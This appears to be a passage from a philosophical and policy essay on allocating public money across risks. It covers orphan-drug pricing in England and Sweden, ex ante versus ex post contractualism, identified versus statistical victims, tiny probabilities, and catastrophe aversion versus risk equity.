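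That result depends heavily on the figure of £15,000 per QALY for existing services. The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, so if existing services had cost the same, there would have been almost no net loss. But very rare diseases can account for only a small part of any loss this large, because so few people have them. Someone who objects to the higher limit because it reduces total health should be at least as worried about the ordinary limit, particularly now that it has risen.

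### Does the public want to give rarity priority?

A democratic health service might accept such losses if its citizens wanted it to. In *Societal views on orphan drugs*, Desser, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2010) asked 1,547 Norwegians aged 40 to 67 to choose between funding treatment for a rare disease and a common one. When the treatments cost the same per patient, 11 per cent chose the rare disease, 24 per cent chose the common disease and 65 per cent had no preference. When the rare disease cost four times as much to treat, 7 per cent chose it, 45 per cent chose the common disease and 47 per cent had no preference.

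Yet the same people strongly supported statements that patients with rare diseases should have equal rights to treatment. The two results are compatible, because people can believe in equal rights until they learn what someone else must give up. People will therefore express much more support for funding rare diseases when asked only about rights than when told which patients would lose.

The way a survey describes the patients also affects which disease people choose to treat. *Prioritizing Rare Diseases* (Wiss, Levin and colleagues, 2017) reports replies from 1,270 people in Sweden. At equal cost, 24 per cent chose the rare disease, 33 per cent chose the common one and 43 per cent had no preference. More people chose the rare disease when the survey gave the proportion of patients who would be treated instead of the number. Treating 100 people might mean treating everyone with a rare disease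 but only 1 per cent of those with a common one, and treating everyone sounds like a greater achievement. Describing an individual patient with the rare disease made people more likely to choose the common one, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

NICE has also asked members of the public to discuss the question at length. McCabe and colleagues report that its Citizens Council recommended that the NHS consider paying premium prices for drugs for very rare diseases. Its three criteria were how severe the disease is, whether it threatens life, and whether there is evidence that the treatment improves health. All three could also apply to a common disease.

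So there is little public support for favouring diseases just because they are rare. But the surveys don't show that people want to maximise health either. In Norway, nearly half of respondents had no preference even when the rare disease cost four times as much to treat. Someone who cared only about getting the most health for the money would have chosen the common disease.

### Why a small total bill is not enough

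The argument that a health service can afford orphan drugs because each has few users has some merit in budget planning. If a new medicine is likely to cost the NHS more than £40 million in any of its first three years, the NHS offers to negotiate with the company and can ask NICE for more time to introduce the drug. A drug with a lower total cost is easier to fund without disrupting other care.

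A small total bill doesn't make a drug better value. A health service that spends £1 million on a drug at £100,000 per QALY gains ten QALYs. It could have gained about 67 by spending the same money at £15,000 per QALY, so the net loss is about 57 QALYs, however large its total budget is.

The losses add up, even if each decision looks small on its own. According to *Changes to NICE ultra-rare pathway*, an article by the patient organisation Genetic Alliance UK, the programme for highly specialised technologies has approved 28 medicines since it started in 2015. If each cost £30 million a year, which is too little to trigger budget negotiations, together they would cost £840 million a year. That would be enough to gain 56,000 QALYs elsewhere at £15,000 each.

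In 2023, TLV expected that the European Union might approve about 150 orphan drugs between 2024 and early 2026. Dividing common diseases into genetic subtypes would create more of them. McCabe and colleagues warned that companies would have a commercial reason to make full use of any special status.

Suppose 30,000 people in England have a severe disease, which researchers divide into 100 genetic types with 300 patients each, and every patient can gain ten QALYs. At the ordinary limit for very severe diseases, the NHS would pay up to £17.9 billion to treat them all. If each type counted as a separate rare disease, it would pay up to £30 billion for the same patients and the same benefit.

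### Where the rules draw the line

Both countries have rules to prevent this. NICE considers subgroups by age, sex, severity or genetic type only if they are clinically meaningful, and it excludes small groups of patients within a common disease. TLV normally counts all patients covered by any of a drug's approved uses, so a company cannot get a higher price by applying for one use at a time.

These rules protect the budget, but they are hard to defend on grounds of equality. If a drug works only for 300 people with a rare type of a common cancer, its development costs are spread over as few patients as those of a drug for a separate rare disease that affects 300 people. The two illnesses may be equally severe and the two drugs equally effective. Yet in England the limit would be at most £59,500 per QALY for the cancer patients and at least £100,000 for the others. NICE also excludes medicines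 made for a single person's genes, although their costs can't be shared with any other patient.

A fixed cut-off also gives companies an incentive to keep patient numbers below it. A company whose drug brings ten QALYs to each of 300 patients could earn up to £300 million under the higher limit. With 310 patients, it would have to use the ordinary route and could earn at most about £184 million. Sweden should largely avoid such jumps, because TLV pays gradually less as the number of patients rises.

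England and Sweden therefore treat small patient numbers as a reason to pay more, but they weigh this against cost, severity and the quality of the evidence. If they held that nobody may have worse access to treatment because their illness is rare, they would also have to extend the higher payments to rare subgroups and mild rare diseases. Neither country has gone that far, and their decisions so far can't settle whether the extra spending is fair. That depends partly on how badly off the patients who go without care as a result are, and no one records who they are.

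## Does a low probability weaken a claim to protection?

A patient with a rare disease is already ill, but C will never harm most of the people it threatens. Expected-harm reasoning counts each resident's possible death from C as a millionth of a certain death. If it is unfair to protect people less because few others face the same danger, it may also seem unfair to protect them less because that danger probably won't harm them.

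There is a good reason to treat a discount for low probability differently from a discount for group size. An official can't learn what a woman stands to lose from the size of her group. But if her yearly risk of death falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000, she has much less to fear and would give up less to remove the danger. People often discount their own dangers in this way. In an example from Stefánsson, someone crosses a road to pick up a $10 bill, although a car might hit them. An authority that weighs claims by their probability treats people much as they treat themselves, and applies the same rule to everyone.

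However, a person's probability of harm can depend on how many others share the danger. Suppose one person will die from a contaminated batch of medicine, and nobody knows who. If 40 people took the medicine, each has a 1 in 40 risk. If 40 million took it, each has a 1 in 40 million risk. One person dies either way, but each claim is a million times weaker in the larger group. Anyone who objects to judging claims by group size has some reason to object here too, although this time the people in large groups are at a disadvantage.

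A remedy can also have a low probability of working. If a single dose of a drug would give one patient a 90 per cent chance of recovery and another a 60 per cent chance, giving it to the patient with the better chance leaves the other with nothing. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor proposes tossing a coin only when the difference in chances is small, extending a compromise he proposed for differences in the numbers of people who could be saved. A rescuer might then toss a coin between chances of 90 and 89 per cent, but not between 90 and 1 per cent.

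### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualists have argued about risk in particular detail. Their theory, which T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that an act is right if it can be justified to everyone it affects. A contractualist compares people's complaints one at a time and acts on the strongest, without adding up weaker ones. People rarely know what will happen, which makes this comparison harder. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, observes that even someone who fires a gun at another person's head can't be certain of causing harm, because they may have forgotten to load it.

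Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view, that the strength of a person's complaint is the harm she might suffer multiplied by her chance of suffering it. On the ex post view, someone who will suffer the full harm has a full complaint, even if nobody yet knows who that person is. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines.

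| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and an independent 0.1 per cent chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 known children die |

On the ex ante view, the second vaccine is best, because a child has a weaker complaint against a 0.1 per cent chance of death than against the certainty of a paralysed leg. The third is worst, because 1,000 known children can each complain of certain death. On the ex post view, the first is best, because some child will almost certainly die under the second, and that child's complaint will be as strong as any under the third.

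Frick supports his answer by considering one child at a time. Suppose that life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 to a girl called Ann, full health is worth 10 and death is worth 0. The first vaccine gives her 8, and the second gives her 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, the official can tell each family that she did what was best for their child, given what she knew. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but, according to Rüger, has since changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

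Critics also object that the ex post view would forbid much of ordinary life. Flying and building bridges will kill someone sooner or later, and on this view that person's complaint would outweigh the convenience to any number of travellers. A strict ex post theorist would find it hard to allow F's makers to sell their device.

### What a better-informed official would choose

Frick's argument relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, on which we should choose an option if it has a higher expected benefit for every person than any other option. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reject this principle for some cases. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind, and a stranger called Teresa can give both of them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with considerably impaired sight, valued at 0.8 on a scale where full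 sight is 1. The second gives one child full sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, valued at 0.65, and each child has an even chance of getting full sight.

The second medicine offers each child 0.825 on average, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. But suppose Teresa cares enough about the worse-off child to choose the first medicine if she knew who would lose. Although she doesn't know whether that will be Adam or Bill, she knows she would choose the first medicine in either case, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should choose it now. It would be no use telling the unlucky child that the gamble was in his interest, since it seemed so only because she lacked information.

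However, some people think an unequal result is less unfair if everyone had an equal chance of doing well. If they are right, Teresa must count the fairness of the gamble as part of its result, and she may then choose the second medicine after all.

The US Preventive Services Task Force faced a similar choice in 2009. It advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly exceeded the expected benefits. Routine screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who were going to be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for one patient has reason to choose what is best for her in expectation. But they think public officials also have a duty to those who will end up worst off, so the small expected advantage to each woman of skipping routine screening is not enough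 to decide the policy.

Rüger's own objection concerns 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will shoot either at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at 25 boxes made of strong glass, slightly disfiguring the people inside. If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist will save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. With full health worth 10 and disfigurement worth 9.5, each hostage can expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view therefore requires letting someone die to spare 25 people a fairly minor injury, just because nobody can see who is in which box.

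A supporter of the ex ante view can reply that every hostage would choose this. But the result is still awkward for contractualists, whose theory was supposed to avoid sacrificing one person for many small benefits. When everyone faces the same odds, comparing individual prospects leads to the same choice as adding up expected harm.

### One certain death or a small risk to five million

Suppose Nadia will certainly die unless an authority pays for her rescue. The same money would remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of five million other people. That would prevent five expected deaths, so an official who adds up expected harm will protect the five million. On Frick's ex ante view, the official should save Nadia, because nobody else has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

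But an expected toll of five deaths can arise in different ways. Exactly five people may carry an undetected gene that makes the danger fatal. Each person may run a separate risk, as with a device that occasionally fails. Or there may be a one-in-a-million chance of a single disaster that would kill all five million.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that hidden victims deserve special attention. He discusses a case of Otsuka's in which the government must release a hazard over either Florida or California. In Florida, a man called Bob Johnson would lose a leg. In California, the hazard would kill the one person among 40 million who has an unknown genetic weakness. Steuwer thinks this person can complain of certain death beforehand, even though no official knows the person's name, because the release would be sure to kill that particular person. If complaints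 were judged instead by the odds for each named Californian, Bob's would be by far the strongest.

If a random process would pick the victim only after the release, Steuwer does not recognise such a complaint, because no particular person is doomed yet. Otsuka would still rather let Bob lose his leg. The same disagreement applies to Nadia's case.

| How the five expected deaths arise | Chance that at least one of the five million dies | Frick's ex ante view | Steuwer's ex ante view | Ex post view |
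|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people have a hidden gene | Certain | Nadia | The five million | The five million |
| Everyone runs a separate random risk | 99.3% | Nadia | Nadia | Probably the five million |
| One disaster would kill everyone | 1 in a million | Nadia | Nadia | Nadia |

The first-row verdicts for the five million assume that numbers may break a tie between equally strong complaints, which Taurek would deny. In the second row, the ex post verdict depends on how the view is interpreted. There is a 0.7 per cent chance that none of the five million will die, so a theorist who discounts complaints accordingly will find Nadia's very slightly stronger. Rüger suggests considering instead how likely it is that enough people will die to outweigh the one known victim. The chance of at least two deaths here is about 96 per cent, so he would presumably protect the five million.

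Steuwer's version is hard to apply in practice. A machine may fail because of a crack that has been there for months, or because of chance events that day. An official would have to know which, because an unknown victim has a full complaint in the first case but not in the second. Rüger doubts that the distinction matters morally, or even that chance exists in nature apart from people's ignorance.

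Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two approaches by counting both the harm people eventually suffer and the risks they live with. Nadia and the five million would then each have a complaint, but an official would still have to decide how to weigh a year of living with a one-in-a-million risk against a death.

### Known victims and statistical victims

Nadia is an identified victim. The people who would die among the five million are statistical victims, because the authority can estimate how many there will be but can't say who. People often feel more strongly moved to help an identified victim, and the moral question is whether knowing who the victim is should make any difference.

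Frick gives a limited defence of favouring identified people. In the example, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of 100 future miners, saving two lives on average. Everyone agrees that rescuing Jones matters more than reducing one future miner's risk by two percentage points. If no future miner has a stronger claim than that, and their claims can't be added together, then Jones should come first.

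Rüger replies that this argument doesn't show that being identified matters. Jones has the stronger claim because he faces certain death, and his claim would be the same if the rescuers knew only that somebody was trapped. In the glass boxes case, all the hostages have the same odds, so Frick's argument gives no reason to care more about Zeta once she is visible. Frick also admits that his view goes too far if the money would protect 1,000 future miners and save 20 lives on average. In that case he would let the much greater loss of life decide, but this requires adding a principle that contractualism was meant to replace.

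Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler object more generally that all lives have equal worth, so there can be no moral basis for preferring identified ones. They were writing about AIDS, where health services could save more people by spending money on prevention instead of on treating known patients. Frick disputes the inference in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, arguing that equal worth does not imply equal claims if one person is certain to die and another has only a small risk. He is right, but his argument makes the size of the risk the reason for priority, and an official can consider that without giving any weight to identity. Tomi Francis thinks the ex ante view still gives identified people implausibly high priority, and argues that it is sometimes better to prevent a small risk to a great many people than to save a few from certain harm.

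Giving more weight to the claims of identified people would also systematically favour patients who need an expensive drug over the untraceable patients who lose care to pay for it. If being identified strengthened a claim, the health service could change what it owed people by looking up their records.

The S group falls in between, because the authority knows the names of all 1,000 members but not which ten will die this year. The members' high risk would give them just as strong a claim if the authority had lost the list of names.

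### Deaths that will probably never happen

F will kill about 100 people each year, though nobody knows who they will be. With C, even the number of deaths in a given year is unpredictable. There are none in 9,999 years out of 10,000, so money spent on preventing C will most likely save nobody. The same is true of the money a chemical firm spends on a safety system against an explosion that would probably never have happened.

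| | F | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly risk for the most exposed person | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies this year | Almost certain | Almost certain | 1 in 10,000 |

The second row gives the strongest complaint on the ex ante view, and the third gives it on a version of the ex post view that discounts for the chance that nobody dies. S comes first on the ex ante view. On this ex post view, F and S produce equally strong complaints, and F comes first if numbers may break the tie. C comes last on both views, although its expected harm equals S's.

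The ex ante view also leads to an extreme division of the budget. With $10 million and the remedies from the earlier calculation, the tenth million spent on S would still lower each member's yearly risk by about 1 in 23,000, while the first million spent on F would lower each resident's risk by only about 1 in 250,000. An official who always acted on the strongest individual complaint would therefore spend everything on S, leaving about 110 expected deaths a year instead of 12. But between F and C, the ex ante view gives the same answer as expected-harm reasoning, because both dangers threaten everyone equally and each resident wants the largest reduction in her own risk.

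Prioritizing F over C doesn't treat anyone as less important, because the same people face both dangers and each person's expected harm from F is ten times as large.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle doesn't help with C either. An official who could foresee the coming year would nearly always learn that C was not going to happen, and would spend nothing on it. In the one case in 10,000 when C was going to happen, she would want to spend as much as possible. Because the best choice depends on something she can't find out, she has to rely on the odds.

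But treating unpredictable deaths as a separate category that matters less would be a mistake. If the country faced 1,000 independent dangers like C, at least one disaster would happen in about 10 per cent of years, and the chance of fifty years without one would be less than 1 per cent. Deaths from at least one of the dangers would be close to inevitable over that period, even though the deaths from any particular danger would still be unpredictable. An official who looked at each danger separately could truthfully say every time that her spending would probably save no one.

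### Risks small enough to ignore

Many regulators ignore some risks, or treat them differently, because their probability is so low. Lawyers call such risks de minimis. Stefánsson explains that ignoring risks below a cut-off probability may save a great deal of time and money on deliberation. A ministry that analysed every conceivable accident would have little time or money left to prevent any of them. This is a reason to neglect small risks when considering them takes more time and money than it is worth, but it doesn't imply that the risks are unimportant.

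Ignoring small risks is a problem because they add up. Suppose a regulator ignores any chemical that gives a person less than a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a year, and then approves 1,000 chemicals with a risk of nine in ten million each. Together they expose everyone to a yearly risk of about 9 in 10,000, nine times HSE's suggested limit for the public. In a country of 10 million people, that would mean about 9,000 deaths a year. Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that people with limited memory and foresight who use such cut-offs will, over time, take greater risks than they would want to on reflection.

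The regulator could instead apply the cut-off to the total, but then she needs to decide which risks belong together. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that any rule for ignoring improbable events depends on how people describe the world. C has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so it counts if the authority ignores only events with a chance below 1 in 50,000. But if an analyst lists ten different causes of C, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, all ten fall below the cut-off and the authority ignores the whole catastrophe.

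Barrington also points out that anyone who ignores events below a probability threshold ignores the differences among them. With a threshold of one in a million, a regulator would see no reason to prefer a reactor with a one-in-a-billion chance of meltdown to one with a one-in-two-million chance, even if the safer design cost nothing extra. She also wouldn't care whether the meltdown would kill ten people or ten million.

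Cut-offs can also conflict with ordinary prudence. Wearing a seat belt on a single journey makes a difference only if there is a crash, which is very unlikely. The online post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests treating the belt as part of a general policy, since the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. That seems right for a driver who makes thousands of similar journeys. It is less helpful to a government facing a disaster unlike any other, because the decision may not belong to any obvious policy.

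### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Without a cut-off, an official may spend everything on something that will almost certainly never happen. Suppose an adviser describes a danger with a one-in-a-billion chance each year of ending humanity, and with it the lives of 10 million billion people who would otherwise have lived. The expected loss is 10 million lives a year, which is 100,000 times the loss from F. Even if the remedy were only a thousandth as strong as the others, each dollar of the authority's $10 million would prevent more expected deaths there than anywhere else, so F, S and C would get nothing.

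Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to use magical powers to harm a vast number of people if she refuses. He is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that he is telling the truth, he can name enough victims that the expected harm of refusing seems to outweigh the loss of the wallet. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, an account of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, notes that ignoring very small probabilities protects against such threats.

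Another way to avoid the problem is to deny that losses can grow without limit. Stefánsson cites the philosopher John Broome, who points out that humanity is a finite species on a finite planet. If the authority counts only its own 10 million residents, a one-in-a-billion danger can have an expected loss of at most one death in 100 years. The problem returns only if the authority counts enormous numbers of future people, or other values with no known upper limit.

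Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that no theory can avoid every unwelcome result. The difficulty arises when an official can exchange a programme that is certain to save one person for one with a 90 per cent chance of saving ten, then exchange that for one with an 81 per cent chance of saving 100, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the number of people by ten and lowers the chance of success by a tenth. After 200 exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion.

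If an official accepts every exchange and concludes that the last programme is better than the first, Beckstead and Thomas call her theory reckless, because she gives up a certain rescue for a minute chance of an enormous one. If she refuses at some point, her theory is timid, because she turns down a gain, however large, to avoid a slight increase in risk. If she accepts each exchange but denies that the last programme is better than the first, she has to give up transitivity, the principle that an option which beats a second one must also beat everything the second one beats. Without that principle, it is hard to see how she could rank programmes at all.

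A de minimis cut-off is one way of being timid, and its drawbacks are easiest to accept when the threshold is extremely low. Bradley Monton has defended a version of this approach, and many people would happily ignore a probability of around 1 in 100 billion billion. That threshold would exclude the mugger's case without affecting seat belts or C. But it would not exclude the adviser's one-in-a-billion danger, and a threshold high enough to do so would also exclude some accidents that engineers normally try to prevent. Kokotajlo (2018) finds it difficult to describe a view that dismisses mainstream projects for protecting the far future without also undermining the case for wearing seat belts, voting or making nuclear reactors safer. He thinks it equally naive to give such projects absolute priority because of a one-in-a-quadrillion chance.

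For a public authority, being slightly timid seems the least bad of these options. The authority can set a very low threshold, apply it to groups of similar dangers rather than to each one, and treat it as a rule for saving time. C would remain well above the threshold.

### When nobody knows the probability

All this assumes that the authority has a single estimate of the probability, but for many catastrophes it has at best a range. Suppose experts agree only that the yearly chance of C lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The next table shows how the division of $10 million that is best for each probability would perform if the true probability were different.

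| Probability of C used to divide the money | Spent on C | Expected deaths left if the true chance is 1 in 100,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 6.2 | 15.2 | 105.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.8 million | 8.5 | 12.2 | 48.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4.9 million | 17.6 | 18.4 | 26.3 |

One cautious rule, which decision theorists call maxmin expected utility, is to choose the option whose worst expected result across the whole range is least bad. Under this rule, the authority would choose the last row, because 26.3 is the smallest number in the final column. The authority would then spend almost half its budget on C, as though the highest estimate were correct. If the lowest estimate is correct, this caution leads to about 11 extra deaths a year.

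Stefánsson mentions a less cautious rule that gives some weight to the best case as well as the worst. Because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability, using this rule here amounts to choosing a probability between the two ends of its range. Weighting the two cases equally means treating C as a danger of about 1 in 2,000 a year and spending $4 million on it. An official who says she cannot assign C a probability would then be choosing one indirectly when she decides how much weight to give the worst case.

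If experts cannot give even a range, the authority could choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under this rule, shelters that reduce the number of deaths in C would receive the entire $10 million. But if the money can only make C less likely, the worst outcome is still 100,000 deaths whatever the authority spends. Although the rule is meant to guard against catastrophe, it would then direct all the money to F and S.

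The precautionary principle is better known, but people disagree about what it means. Most versions require special care when scientists are uncertain and an action could lead to catastrophe. The principle may be a good reason not to dismiss C for lack of a precise figure. But the authority can't work out from it whether special care means spending $2 million or $5 million, or how many deaths from F it may accept in return.

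Stefánsson also considers waiting for better evidence, or choosing an option that will be easy to change later. Both make sense if research can narrow the range, since the table shows that a bad estimate can lead to dozens more deaths a year. The authority would learn very little by just waiting to see whether C happens. The chance of fifty years without C is 99.5 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and 95 per cent if it is 1 in 1,000.

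Even a precise estimate may be less informative than it looks, because the model behind it could be wrong. Suppose that engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of some disaster. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have overlooked a way for it to happen, and if they have, the real risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall probability is then

0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/10,000

or about 1 in 10 million, roughly a hundred times the engineers' figure. An authority that ignored dangers below 1 in 50 million would leave this one out if it trusted the model completely, and include it once it allowed for the chance of error. Nearly all the risk now comes from what the engineers may have missed. Halving their one-in-a-billion estimate would lower the total by only about half a per cent, while a review that halved the chance of an oversight would cut it almost in half.

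## Should a rare catastrophe count for more than its expected harm?

Even if the authority knew C's probability exactly, it might think that 100,000 deaths at once are worse than 100,000 deaths spread over time. People often react as if they are. In November 2000, a fire on a mountain train at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people. Stefánsson notes that the country observed two days of national mourning and that the regional governor called the fire a catastrophe. *Number of persons killed in road traffic accidents*, a table of European statistics, gives 976 deaths on Austrian roads that year, more than six times as many, but few people would call those a catastrophe. Stefánsson understates this contrast because he dates the fire to 2010 and compares it with that year's 552 road deaths, a figure from WHO's country profile *Austria*.

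### Three definitions of catastrophe

Stefánsson takes one definition from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who calls an outcome a catastrophe if it is bad enough to fall below some threshold. The Kaprun fire might fall below Austria's threshold even if no single road accident did. But 155 road deaths might also fall below it if they counted as one outcome, for example because a government had caused them all by raising the speed limit. Whether the deaths count as a catastrophe therefore depends on how people divide events into outcomes. Peterson has also proved that aversion to catastrophes defined in this way violates some principles of rational choice weaker than those of expected-utility theory.

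The decision analyst Ralph Keeney compares risks instead of outcomes. He calls one risk more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but the first could kill more people at once. Suppose one person dies on the roads every day, and each day there is a 1 in 155 chance of a train fire that kills 155. Both risks have one expected death a day, but the train risk is more catastrophic. C is more catastrophic than S for the same reason. Keeney's definition can't rank C against F, because their expected deaths differ, and it doesn't work when nobody knows the probabilities.

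The judge Richard Posner counts a harm as a catastrophe only if it is "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events". The Kaprun fire fits this description, unlike a year of road deaths. If catastrophes differ in kind from ordinary losses, an official might refuse to weigh the two against each other. Stefánsson imagines a project that would raise the world's income by 0.1 per cent but might cause human extinction. According to expected-utility theory, the project is worthwhile if the risk is small enough. Someone who rejects the project however small the risk would have to give C the authority's whole budget, as long as each extra dollar made the catastrophe slightly less likely.

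Most formal work uses Keeney's definition or an extension of it, because it separates how bunched the deaths are from how many are expected. Under this definition, catastrophe aversion means preferring the less catastrophic of two risks with equal expected deaths. If protection against S and C cost the same, a catastrophe-averse authority would protect people from C first.

### Keeney's conflict

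In *Equity and Public Risk*, published in 1980, Keeney showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with risk equity, the preference for spreading the risk of death evenly across individuals. An example with two people is enough to show why. Let p be Ann's chance of dying and q be Bob's, and suppose that the risks are independent, so that one person's death doesn't change the other's chances. Then

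chance that both die = pq

chance that exactly one dies = p + q − 2pq

chance that neither dies = 1 − p − q + pq

Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) stand for how good the result is for society if nobody dies, one person dies or both die. Multiplying each by its probability and collecting the terms gives

expected utility = (1 − p − q)u(0) + (p + q)u(1) + pq[u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]

If the expected number of deaths, p + q, stays the same, only the last term depends on how Ann and Bob share the risk. The product pq is largest when their risks are equal, so an official who prefers equal risks must think that the bracket is positive, which means that the first death is a greater loss than the second. A catastrophe-averse official thinks that the second death is the greater loss. For her the bracket is negative, so she wants to make pq as small as possible, which she can do by putting all the risk on one person.

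| | Both die | One dies | Nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's risk is 20 per cent and Bob's is zero | 0 | 20% | 80% |
| Each has a 10 per cent risk | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Equal risks raise the chance that both people die and, by the same amount, the chance that neither does. An official who prefers equal risks here therefore prefers the larger chance of a double death. She may object that she values fair shares of risk for their own sake and regards the double death as an unwelcome side effect. Keeney's formula cannot represent that reason, because its utilities depend only on the number of deaths. She can add fairness as a separate aim, but she must then decide how much clustering of deaths to accept in exchange for it.

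When risks are independent, the conflict is very small in a large population. If the authority could spread the risk from S evenly over all 10 million residents, there would still be ten expected deaths a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly number typically differs from its average, would rise only from 3.15 to 3.16. For C it is about 1,000. C is so much more catastrophic because its deaths would have a common cause, whereas Keeney's proof assumes that deaths are independent.

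### When people's risks are linked

*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) dropped the assumption that people's risks are independent. One of its examples has two people, here called Ann and Bob, and eight equally likely cases. Ann dies in four cases and Bob in two. Their risks are independent, so they both die in one case. An official then shifts some of Ann's risk to Bob, so that each dies in three cases. The effect of this shift depends on how often their deaths now coincide.

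| | Cases in which both die | Cases in which one dies | Cases in which nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After it, if the deaths never coincide | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| After it, if they coincide once | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After it, if they always coincide | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Equal risks can therefore be less catastrophic than unequal ones, equally catastrophic or more so. For two people, Bernard and colleagues prove that Keeney's conflict between equalizing risks and avoiding catastrophe remains unless the correlation between the two risks falls far enough. With more people, the same test applies if equalizing risks doesn't change the links between everyone else's risks. Otherwise, there is no general answer.

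Some safety measures make people's risks more equal but also more closely linked. Bernard and colleagues mention a navigation system that makes up for differences in driving skill, but in which a software fault could crash every car on the same day.

Other measures can serve both aims. Suppose a chemical store has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of exploding and killing all 1,000 people in a town. The authority could replace it with two stores half the size, in separate towns of 1,000 people. If each store had the same chance of exploding but would kill only 500 people, there would still be one expected death a year. The two towns would share the risk equally, and the chance of more than 500 deaths in a year would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, because both stores would have to explode. An official who knew only Keeney's original result might not look for such a measure.

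### How welfare rules treat a shared fate

Keeney's formula counts deaths, but economists have also compared rules based on how well each person fares. Rheinberger and Treich test several of these rules on an example from the economist Peter Diamond, with two people and a coin toss. In the first version, both people live if the coin lands heads and both die if it lands tails. In the second, the coin decides which one of them dies. In the third, one of them, Bob, dies whichever way it lands. Each version has one expected death.

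The next table gives each survivor a well-being of 1 and each person who dies a well-being of 0. For rules that give extra weight to badly off people, it uses the square root of well-being. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Both live or both die | The coin picks who dies | Bob always dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
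| Equally distributed equivalent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophe-sensitive | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

A utilitarian adds up everyone's expected well-being, so she is indifferent between the three versions. An ex ante prioritarian gives extra weight to people with poor prospects, so she objects to Bob's certain death but doesn't mind whether two deaths occur together. An ex post prioritarian gives extra weight to people who end up badly off. She is also indifferent between the versions, because one death is expected in each.

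The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed the equally distributed equivalent, which is the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual result if everybody had it. When one person lives and the other dies, that level is 0.25, because the inequality between them lowers it. When both live it is 1, and when both die it is 0, so an equal chance of each gives an average of 0.5. A concern for equal results therefore favours the version in which both may die.

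Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber's catastrophe-sensitive rule can have the opposite effect. With the setting used in the table, the first survivor adds 1 to the score and the second adds only 0.5, so one certain survivor scores higher than an even chance of two or none. But the rule gives a fair coin toss the same score as Bob's certain death, so an official who wants to avoid both bunched deaths and unfair chances needs a more complicated rule. Adler and colleagues find that standard cost-benefit analysis gives no weight to whether deaths are bunched.

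Rules that give extra weight to deaths that happen together can also reject a change that makes everyone safer. Suppose an authority counts an accident with d deaths as d^1.2, so one death counts as 1 and 100,000 deaths in one accident count as a million. Each of 10 million residents faces a separate one-in-a-million risk of death each year, which gives a weighted harm of 10 a year. The authority could replace this danger with a 1 in 20,000 annual chance of a disaster that would kill 100,000 residents at random. Every resident's risk would fall by half, but the weighted harm would rise to 50 a year, so the authority would refuse.

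Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also reject some options that everyone would prefer in advance, but they do so out of concern for whoever will end up worst off. That reason doesn't apply here, because someone who dies in a disaster is no worse off than someone who dies alone.

The other drawback is that the value of saving one person can depend on what happens to people whom the decision doesn't affect. If the authority applied the same formula to all the deaths in a year, saving someone would count for more in a year when a flood had killed 1,000 others, even if the flood had nothing to do with that person's danger.

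Giving catastrophes extra weight is hard to reconcile with equal claims. Under the 1.2 rule, each death in C counts as much as ten deaths from F, although the victims of C lose no more than the victims of F. A victim of F could object to counting for less because nobody else died in the same accident, just as people in the S group object to counting for less because few others share their danger.

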